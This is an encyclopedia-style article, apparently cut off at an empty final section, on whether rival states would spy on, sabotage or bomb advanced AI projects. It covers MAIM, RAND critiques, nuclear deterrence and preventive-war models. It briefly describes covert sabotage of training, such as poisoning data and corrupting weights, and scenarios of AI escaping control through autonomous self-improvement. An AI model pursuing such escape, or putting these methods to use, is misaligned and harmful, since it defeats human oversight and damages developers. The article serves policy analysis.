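# Whether states and laboratories with advanced AI become targets of rivals' cyber and military attacks

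## AI projects as targets, and the ideas borrowed from nuclear strategy

States and companies that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) own things that their rivals might want to steal, slow down or destroy. The question of whether, when and how rivals will attack them became harder to put off in 2026, when armed forces bombed data centres in two wars. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March (The Intercept, 2026), and Ukrainian drones set fire to a site of the Russian technology company Yandex in October (Meduza, *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers*, 2026).

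Strategists had meanwhile begun to write about attacks with another purpose, to stop a rival country from building an AI capable enough to upset the balance of power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any great power that feels threatened to make such attacks. RAND, the American research organisation where analysts did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, has since published several papers on how to avoid such attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls on the US government to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure.

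Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans as the standard. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, adds that AGI must be able to improve itself without help, which could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone had time to respond. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

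### What an attacker could go for

An advanced AI project needs people who know how to build a model, many specialised chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them. An attacker can target any of these or the finished model. How much an attack achieves depends on whether the owner can copy, hide or replace the target.

- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, fit in a computer file, so the owner can copy them cheaply, hide the copies and restore a lost one. A thief with a copy and enough chips can run the model too.
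- Research knowledge, such as code, training methods and records of what failed, is easy to copy but hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues reckon that one undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on the AI projects of most companies. Some of it exists only in people's heads, and a laboratory would have to work that part out again.
- Chips cannot be copied without a factory, though an owner can move and conceal them in small numbers. Replacing them depends on a willing seller: Western sanctions already prevent Yandex from upgrading its most powerful computer, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes.
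- Data centres stay where they are. A conventional one covers around 100,000 square feet and those for advanced AI can be much larger, according to Mint's *Decoded*, so hiding one is difficult and replacing it means another construction project.
- The power supply stands mostly in the open. Operators can repair lines and install spare generators, but until they do, servers without a scratch on them sit idle.
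- Chip factories are few, conspicuous and slow to build, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come out of one place, Taiwan.
- Staff are impossible to copy. An employer can guard them or keep their names quiet, and can train successors, at a cost in time.

Compute usually means chips and the data centres and power that serve them. A spy can steal information, such as a model's weights, while the owner goes on using it, whereas an attacker who bombs a data centre destroys compute without gaining any ability to build AI. Compute and information also depend on each other. Weights, for example, can't be used without chips.

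### From spying to bombing

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the means of attack as a ladder, starting with acts that the victim may never notice.

Espionage and theft are at the bottom of the ladder. In 2016 North Korean hackers broke into the data centre where South Korea's defence ministry had gathered its computer systems and copied about 235 gigabytes of classified files, leaving the originals in place (War on the Rocks, *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, 2025). Spying also supports attacks higher on the ladder, because an attacker has to learn what to hit.

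Hidden sabotage comes next. Sabotage is deliberate physical or digital damage to a project, and it can be open or hidden. In the hidden kind, a bribed or blackmailed insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might gradually degrade the training process, so that an expensive model turns out mediocre. Training results vary by chance even when nothing is wrong, so the developer may blame bad luck.

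An open cyberattack, made without that disguise, might shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, or erase what the servers hold. War on the Rocks reports that in April 2024 Ukrainian hackers working with the country's security service took down a Russian data centre, OwenCloud.ru, and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. The next rung is a kinetic attack, which uses physical force such as a drone, missile or bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues add a last rung, on which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

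Some methods don't fit well on the ladder. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, includes assassination, coercive threats and psychological warfare. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a hostile state could exploit the resentment many communities already feel towards data centres and the electricity and water projects that serve them. More open attacks are also not necessarily more harmful, since a subtle fault in a chip factory could set a country back further than a drone strike.

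The openness of an attack does affect attribution, which means establishing who carried it out. A government will usually know whom to blame for a missile strike on its data centre, but it may not realise that an attack caused a training run to go wrong.

### Why anyone would do it

An attacker that wants the capability for itself will steal it, and has reason to leave the victim's laboratory running. Mueller thinks China's leaders might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, obtain the results by espionage, and count on being better at applying the technology.

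An attacker who wants to delay a rival's AI project has to damage something that takes a long time to replace. The motive would usually be fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the worry that the United States might obtain powerful AI well before anyone else and use it to undermine other countries' survival. Governments that took this seriously might be tempted to fight early. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a second fear, that the leading country loses control of its own AI and endangers everyone. The leading country may also want to delay its rivals so that it stays ahead.

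War would give states a reason to attack AI projects that doesn't depend on any theory about AI. Mueller observes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its armed forces or its economy, whatever had started the war. An attacker with this aim cares about a data centre's current work, and may be satisfied with an interruption that would barely delay a ten-year research programme.

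A state may also attack to force a concession or to retaliate for an earlier attack. In these cases the victim usually has to know who attacked, so a covert method would defeat the purpose.

An attacker can have several of these motives at once, and different motives can lead to the same attack. A strike on a data centre is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the attacker was trying to stop an AI project. Judging the motive also requires knowing what else the data centre was used for and what else the two countries were doing to each other.

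### First strikes and second strikes

Writers on AI have taken much of their vocabulary from Cold War nuclear strategists, including the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack when no strike is imminent, to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, but merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a government superintelligence compound in the American desert as vulnerable to "preemptive attack", but a strike on a project still years from producing a weapon would be preventive.

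The other borrowed distinction, between a first strike and a second, comes from an argument about whether nuclear weapons keep the peace by themselves. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper that appeared as an article in January 1959, argued that they do not. Many people in the 1950s assumed that they did, since no sane government would attack a country that could answer with hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter held that deterrence depends on how many weapons would still work after an enemy attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. He called this a capability to strike second, and thought governments that boasted of matching Soviet bombers and rockets were counting the wrong thing.

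A journalist of the time had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving an attack of that size at about one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate places in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself. Survival was also only one of six requirements. A retaliatory force has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its target in spite of shelters and evacuation. The attacker can study all six requirements and choose the moment that suits it best.

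Spreading the force out helps only up to a point, because the defender must pay to build and run each extra base, while the attacker needs just one more weapon. Data centre owners face the same imbalance. According to one commentator in The Week's *Data centers*, a drone that costs less than a new car can cripple digital infrastructure worth billions.

Wohlstetter wanted survivability, the ability of a force or capability to keep working after an enemy's first strike. When two nuclear powers both have it, the result is Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which each can destroy the other even after being struck first. American policy moved towards accepting MAD partly because of cost. A study led by the Air Force general Glenn Kent, described in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, found that whatever the United States spent on limiting the damage from an attack, the Soviet Union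 could spend less to overwhelm those defenses with a larger attack.

Nuclear rivals do not have to like their mutual vulnerability, and Milne (2017) asks whether they really regard it as inescapable. Much of the alarm about superintelligence is a fear that one side will escape it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that finds every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that can stop any missiles left after a first strike. A country with these capabilities could strike first and survive.

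Writers on AI have drawn opposite advice from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues value the vulnerability in MAD and want the great powers to leave their data centres exposed to one another, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are closer to Wohlstetter. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less.

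### Denial, punishment and the four views

Resilience is a form of deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening to make the attacker suffer. A simple inequality shows how they fit together. An attack looks worthwhile to a calculating government when

p × B > C + q × R

where p is the chance that the attack works, B is what success would gain or the loss it would avert, C is the cost of mounting the attack, q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and hits back, and R is the harm this would do. Denial lowers p. Punishment raises q or R.

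The formula also shows the weaknesses of denial and punishment. If an attack takes almost no resources and nobody can trace it, the right-hand side is close to zero, and even a poor chance of success justifies trying. Mueller makes this point about denial and adds that some ways of attacking AI take very few resources. Punishment is less likely to deter small or ambiguous attacks, because few would believe a threat of major war over a corrupted training run. All the terms are the attacker's own estimates, so a government that wrongly believes its rival is a month from superintelligence will act on a very large B.

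There are four views of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for superintelligence provokes sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others expect preventive attacks on AI projects to be very rare. Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions, but find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A third view is that data centres are ordinary military targets, attacked because they support a war already under way. The fourth is that rivals mainly want to steal AI and have little reason to destroy what they are copying.

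The views differ on four points, each of which corresponds to something in the inequality. The first is the size of the stake. Hendrycks and colleagues think sole possession of superintelligence could end the nuclear balance, whereas the political scientist James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would leave nuclear states vulnerable to one another, which makes B far smaller. The second is how long the damage lasts, since B also shrinks if the victim can restore a copy or buy new chips. The third is whether rivals can see the target, which determines much of p. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects to MAIM on the grounds that each country has hundreds of AI-related sites to hit and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The fourth is the consequence for the attacker, which may be almost nothing for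 a hidden intrusion but could be nuclear war for a missile strike on the United States or China.

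## The view that a bid for superintelligence provokes sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their argument is mostly about B, the loss an attacker hopes to avert. They think that a government might not survive if a rival reaches superintelligence first, that it will therefore sabotage the rival's project if it can, and that the rival, knowing this, may hold back.

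### Two ways a rival's success could be fatal

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that built superintelligence and kept control of it would have a monopoly on power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay answering critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that such a country might perfect missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They worry more about how quickly it could invent and field new weapons, because its rivals would always be preparing for the previous ones. They also think promises would do little to reassure rivals, and write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was for peaceful use.

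The rival might instead lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues link this danger to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. People could hardly check work done at that pace, and a developer in a race would be reluctant to stop to check it. Because the resulting AI might not obey anyone, Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a country's allies would be alarmed if the country began a recursion.

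Sabotage is a response to both a rival's monopoly and an AI that nobody controls, so a frightened government would not have to decide which was more likely. A country that fears a monopoly could instead try to catch up or steal the model, but neither would prevent an uncontrolled AI, and a second hurried project would probably make one more likely.

Some critics doubt that the stakes are so high. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that American and Chinese AI are only months apart, which does not suggest an emerging monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be decisive once AI starts improving itself recursively. They cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written about turning a temporary lead into a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has written about doing ten years of research in one. These statements are evidence of what the companies expect, but weaker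 evidence that their plans will work. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument only requires governments to fear that the plans will work, though, and they are probably right that no government would stake its security on the companies being wrong.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney raises the further difficulty that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable a nuclear power's weapons before that power noticed and intervened. The theory also works only if AI improves at a moderate speed. If AI improves too fast, rivals are caught off guard, and if too slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks improvement over months or years would probably leave China time to respond.

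### Climbing the ladder

The ladder of attacks, from espionage up to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, is also an order of preference. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to begin by spying, because it has to learn what to hit. If it found a threatening project, it would try hidden sabotage, which they compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It would turn to open cyberattacks if secrecy limited it too much. If those failed too, it might consider bombing, though they think this is probably unnecessary. They call all of these "maiming attacks".

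Most of their practical detail concerns digital sabotage. An attacker could tamper with training data, corrupt the weights, or disrupt the software that lets a training run continue when some of its chips fail. Some chips are always failing in a cluster of many thousands, so the developer could easily mistake that last kind of damage for ordinary trouble.

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, without any treaty, because rivals have a strong motive for sabotage and the projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that a developer that tried to fix these weaknesses would fall behind competitors that didn't.

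These are reasons to think that states could sabotage a project and might want to, but they don't show that any state has done so. The absence of known cases also proves little, because the result of a successful hidden attack would look like a model that had performed worse than expected.

A formal model gives the prediction some support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Both countries would grow richest by cooperating, yet both choose sabotage. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps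 players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Any Prisoner's Dilemma ends with the players acting against each other, so the basic game's relevance depends on whether the two governments face such payoffs. In this model both countries carry out sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of it will be enough.

The name MAIM refers both to a prediction that rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence and to a hope that the threat of sabotage will deter one. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used it for the situation that already exists. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling that situation unstructured pre-emption and using MAIM for the more stable arrangement that could replace it. If China crippled an American training run next year, the attack would confirm the prediction, but it would also mean that deterrence had failed.

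Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing such attacks, not advocating them, but in the same chapter they suggest that states improve their cyberweapons against AI projects so that they don't need bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing its successors unsupervised, "disruption would clearly be warranted".

The advice is also aimed at Americans who have proposed a government crash programme for superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues object that supporters of the idea assume rivals would not interfere. They argue that a government that started such a programme for its own safety would give every other nuclear power a reason to attack it.

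### What would keep it stable

Left alone, this situation could produce a war by mistake, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to make that less likely.

They want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge. A state is less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a general war if it already knows that its rival would answer a dangerous project with one, and roughly what would follow if the cyberattack failed. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose talks among several states to define and revise the limits. They think a basic version of MAIM needs no new treaty, though the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

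Large data centres should be built far from cities so that an attack on them would kill fewer civilians. The nuclear powers put many of their missile silos in thinly populated areas for the same reason. But a strike that kills hardly anyone is likely to bring a milder response, which lowers R, the term in the inequality for the harm the attacker expects in return. Building data centres in remote places might therefore make an attack more tempting.

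The rival also needs some way to see that a data centre is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Inspection could spare the many data centres that only run consumer services from sabotage. A human inspector might leak commercial or military secrets, so they suggest AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether the operator is following the rules. Such inspectors are still speculative, and it is disputed whether rivals could see enough without them.

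They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might be harder to deter than governments with more to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a step towards war.

Nearly all of these measures need the rival's consent. A country can choose where to put its own data centres, but an agreed escalation ladder requires at least two governments. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade the rival to negotiate, since states are unlikely to rush into inspections without a strong reason. They see MAIM as a way to get through some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

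### How MAIM differs from MAD

MAIM works quite differently from the nuclear stalemate of MAD, despite the similar name. Under MAD, a government refrains from attacking because the victim could still destroy it afterwards, whereas under MAIM, it refrains from a bid for superintelligence because rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAD as retaliation and MAIM as pre-emption, and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

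| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is close to AI dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay exposed | Each side's cities and industry | Each side's AI projects |
| What the responding state must know | Who attacked | How far the rival has got |
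| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Stops or delays one project, at some risk of war |

MAD therefore needs what Wohlstetter asked for, a force that can still retaliate after the enemy strikes first. The government also has to convince its rival that it would use that force, which is hard because retaliation would by then save nobody. MAIM mostly avoids this problem because a state gets something it wants by sabotaging a dangerous project, which makes its threat easy to believe.

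Other requirements are harder to meet than in nuclear deterrence. A government can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates because the attack is unmistakable, but under MAIM it has to act on a forecast. Acting too early means attacking a harmless project, while waiting too long may leave it facing the monopoly it feared. The sabotage also has to set the developer back by more than the time it takes to restore a copy.

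Wildeford and Delaney criticise MAIM because it lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and because it is hard to establish who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it could not name the saboteur. That is a good answer for simple prevention, but it works less well for their further claim that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If a spoiled training run looks like bad luck, the developer gets no warning and will probably try again. To warn the developer, the saboteur has to let it know of the attack and at least suspect where it came from, and the developer can then retaliate.

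MAIM would exist alongside the nuclear stalemate. China and the United States would still have their nuclear missiles, so either country would risk nuclear retaliation if it openly attacked the other's data centres.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Within days of the original paper, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its programme whether it gives up its bid for superintelligence or carries on and suffers sabotage. Since the loss is about the same either way, they argued, the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection in full in their reply.

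Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let V be the value a government puts on winning the race, L the harm it suffers if rivals stop it, and A the value of staying with the kinds of AI that rivals tolerate. If s is the chance that rivals succeed in stopping it, the government has reason to hold back only when

s > (V − A) / (V + L)

If V is 100, L is 10 for the wasted money and time, and A is zero because holding back leaves the government with nothing, rivals need a better than 91 per cent chance of success to deter it. Under MAD, L is the destruction of the country. If L is therefore 10,000 and the other numbers are unchanged, a one per cent chance of retaliation is enough. So MAIM, unlike MAD, fails to deter when there is much doubt about whether the threat would work.

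Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply concerns A, the value of holding back. They want states to threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, above all a recursion, and to leave the rest of AI development alone. A government that held back would then keep most of the economic and military benefits of ordinary AI. If those are worth 40, the chance of sabotage needed to deter it falls from 91 per cent to about 55. But A is only worth that much if the rival holds back too, so inspection is needed again.

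They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to be deterred. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it protected its project while refusing talks and inspections, others would know what it intended and could consider stronger action. But protection is weak evidence of bad intent, because a country that feared a surprise attack would protect its data centres whatever its own plans were. Two of the RAND commentators have since proposed alternatives that rely on such protection. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, to which Mazarr adds mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Under MAIM as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, a nervous rival might read these precautions as preparation for a bid.

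Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total power is the coercive act and other states may treat it as an act of war. They disagree about whether the attack would be pre-emptive or preventive. Sabotage is pre-emptive only if a superintelligence project is itself the start of an assault. Most such projects look more like research that might later produce a weapon, at least until someone has evidence that their owners intend to use the result against others. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

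Rehman and colleagues also warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, adds that a sudden jump in capability could surprise a rival and provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race itself. They argue that any race for superintelligence would tempt states to strike early, and that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might even prefer a preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. In their view, MAIM would at least make the contest more orderly.

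How well that answer works depends on what governments would do without the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because that is their job even when tensions are low. If so, talking about limits probably helps. But a government that adopts MAIM as policy will presumably build more tools for sabotage and keep them readier for use, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

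### Where the line would be

A threat of sabotage is hard to comply with if nobody knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, a recursion in which AI does the research fully autonomously rather than helping human researchers. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold to guide anyone.

David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for one to begin would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, it would take months to years. If the shorter estimate proved right, states could use the same inspections to enforce a limit at an earlier stage.

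They also answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on loose words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. States can clarify a vague line through continuing talks or, if talks fail, through the first small acts of sabotage.

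The comparison with the power grid makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is. Rivals may have left the grid alone because they had no good reason to attack it in peacetime, despite what the generals said. An attack on a grid also happens at a definite time, and a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas research is automated gradually inside a company. A laboratory could let AI do nearly all the work and keep a few people to approve the experiments, and its managers could truthfully say that it was not fully autonomous. A rival would have to decide whether those few people made any difference.

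Vague red lines are safest when a mistake is easy to correct, as may be the case with a minor intrusion that delays a training run by a week. A mistaken missile strike is plainly not easy to correct, so the further a state escalates, the more exact its red line would need to be.

### A Washington think tank considers intervention

The idea appeared in August 2026 in *Superpowers and AGI*, a policy report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a well-connected Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes recommends that policymakers run an exercise to find out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now second in charge of Indo-Pacific research at CNAS.

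*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the passages that drew the most attention, in which Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on the final option, missile and bomb strikes, which Stokes calls the most dangerous, with the greatest risk of escalation. The order of these options is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder.

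Stokes asks Washington to study whether and when it might act, including by force, but does not call for strikes, so the headlines make the proposal sound bolder than it is. Stokes also declines to predict whether or when AGI will arrive, and asks the reader to assume that it is imminent or already exists. Both news articles wrongly present Stokes as believing that AGI is inevitable.

Stokes is also more doubtful than Hendrycks about what an attack would prevent. In CNAS's summary of the findings, building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either country. The owner would have to use the AI for important tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this would fail. Stokes examines five routes by which AGI could shift the balance of power and finds limits to each: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of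 control, and political effects at home and abroad. Stokes adds that China's AI community doesn't pursue AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does and may never do so, though the goal is becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

These doubts weaken the case for striking early. If a country needs years to turn AGI into power, its rival can watch what happens, copy the technology, and respond to actual weapons when they appear. Stokes seems to expect such a delay, since another of the recommendations is that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Loss of control is an exception, because the danger from an AI that had escaped its makers would not depend on how soon they found a profitable use for it.

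An exercise makes sense on either assumption, because it takes few resources and might persuade officials never to try. It would also need better information than governments have now. Stokes recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the thresholds that leading systems pass, and warns that AGI may arrive without a single identifiable moment. A plan to intervene just before AGI, like the red line around recursion, depends on knowing when that point has been reached.

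American laboratories were still some months ahead when Stokes wrote, so for now China is more likely to be the "laggard state". Chinese planners can apply the same reasoning to data centres in Virginia or Texas. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts have noticed this, and TechRadar's reporter asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American sites to protect itself.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives no sign of accepting such a bargain. It calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and says that China will not let the idea succeed. It argues that the global digital order will collapse once a government can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The commentary blames an American wish to keep technological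 supremacy, and calls for open cooperation on AI. It also stresses CNAS's closeness to official Washington and suggests that the idea could later become policy.

The newspaper commentary treats even an American think tank's discussion of strikes as a provocation, which is evidence against the hope that states will soon come to regard sabotage of AI projects as legitimate self-defence. But it is not a statement of Chinese military policy, and a government quietly preparing its own cyberattacks might publish the same words. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, similarly called strikes based on how China might one day use its data centres "the height of recklessness".

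Agreed limits would require direct talks between the two governments, which have at least begun talking about AI. CNAS reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

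## The view that preventive attack on AI projects is unlikely

Hendrycks and colleagues start from how much a government would fear a rival's superintelligence. Political scientists who study war tend to start from the observation that governments have often watched a rival grow stronger but only sometimes attacked it. Their theory of when governments attack predates the worry about AI, and most who have applied it to AI think war is unlikely, at least between countries with nuclear weapons.

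### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the result should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it would have won. James Fearon asked in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why they sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger may promise to keep respecting its neighbour's interests, and may even mean it, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise later. The neighbour may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell argued more generally in 2006 that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that no offer made today can make up for what the declining state will lose.

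In a two-period model, two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each period. One state is declining, so it would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and with a lower probability, p₂, if it fought later. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and fighting in either period lowers the declining state's payoff by c.

Fighting now is worth 2p₁ − c, since a win brings the prize twice. To find the value of peace, start from the second period. By then the rising state needs to offer only what its rival could get by fighting, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if that is negative. In the first period it can offer the whole prize at most, which is 1. The declining state therefore attacks when

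2p₁ − c > 1 + max(0, p₂ − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a declining state's odds of winning a war fall from 0.7 to 0.2 and that war reduces its payoff by 0.1. Fighting now yields 1.3, while peace yields at most 1.1, which is 1.0 for getting everything now plus 0.1 from a later war. The declining state therefore attacks, even if the rising state offers everything it can. If war instead reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.5, fighting now yields 0.9. A later war would be worth less than nothing, so peace yields at most 1.0, and it waits.

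The risk of nuclear war could easily raise the expected loss that far. A one-in-twenty chance of losing ten times the value of the prize in a nuclear exchange is by itself an expected loss of half the prize's value (0.5).

The speed of the shift in power matters as well as the damage war would do. If the odds of winning fall only from 0.7 to 0.5, even the less destructive war is no longer worthwhile, because peace is then worth up to 1.4 and fighting is worth 1.3.

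In the costly case, though, peace requires the rising state to hand over at least 0.9 of the first period's prize. If it offers only 0.7, the declining state attacks. It is hard to imagine a government being so generous to a rival it was about to overtake. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be to share the technology, or its benefits, before the lead became decisive. The declining state stays peaceful regardless of the offer only when war costs more than 1.4. A full nuclear war would cost far more than that, but a government contemplating an attack may persuade itself that one won't follow.

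The model also treats the shift in power as something nobody chooses, as when one population grows faster than another, but building advanced AI is a decision. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that when a shift in power results from a decision, war is less likely if each side can see what the other is doing, because a government that expects an attack on its arms programme will not start the programme. The danger comes from programmes that a state might hide. The state may gamble on finishing in secret, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without proof that the programme exists.

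### What the theory implies for AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this body of theory to AGI. They ask how its development would affect relations between states, leaving aside whether engineers can build it.

Their framework has four variables: the shift in power a government expects, how effective the different kinds of preventive action would be, what each would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. Clark (2025) quotes these from a later version in *Import AI 430*. The two-period model already includes the shift and the cost. Effectiveness matters because an attack may fail or delay the rival only briefly.

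Whether conflict is inevitable matters because a stronger rival might leave its neighbour alone. Suppose, in the example where war does little damage, that a friendly rival would let the declining state keep 0.7 of the prize in the second period, while a hostile one would leave it with 0.1. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of hostility is above two-thirds. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands as conflict, so a government could think conflict inevitable without expecting an invasion.

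In their analysis, the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. According to the later version, leaders might "roll the iron dice" only if they believed that the shift was decisive and irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway. A government that doubts any of these has reason to wait.

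Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The model may explain the difference. The only country with AGI might have a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and a 0.5 chance once its rival has caught up. If war reduces its payoff by 0.1, attacking yields 1.7 and peace at most 1.4, so it attacks. A country about to fall behind might have an even chance now and a 0.1 chance later. Attacking would yield 0.9 and peace up to 1.0, so it waits. In this model, a state with no better than even odds never attacks if its rival is willing to concede enough to keep the peace. The country with AGI would also know that the technology was real and could use it in the attack, whereas a country behind in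 the race would have to act on an estimate.

This would make whichever country is ahead the more likely attacker. Jacob Stokes's proposal to study intervening against a Chinese AGI project fits this pattern because it came from Washington, though a think tank's recommendation is thin evidence of what a government would do. The pattern fits less well with MAIM, in which the countries that are behind do most of the sabotage.

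### War and smaller attacks

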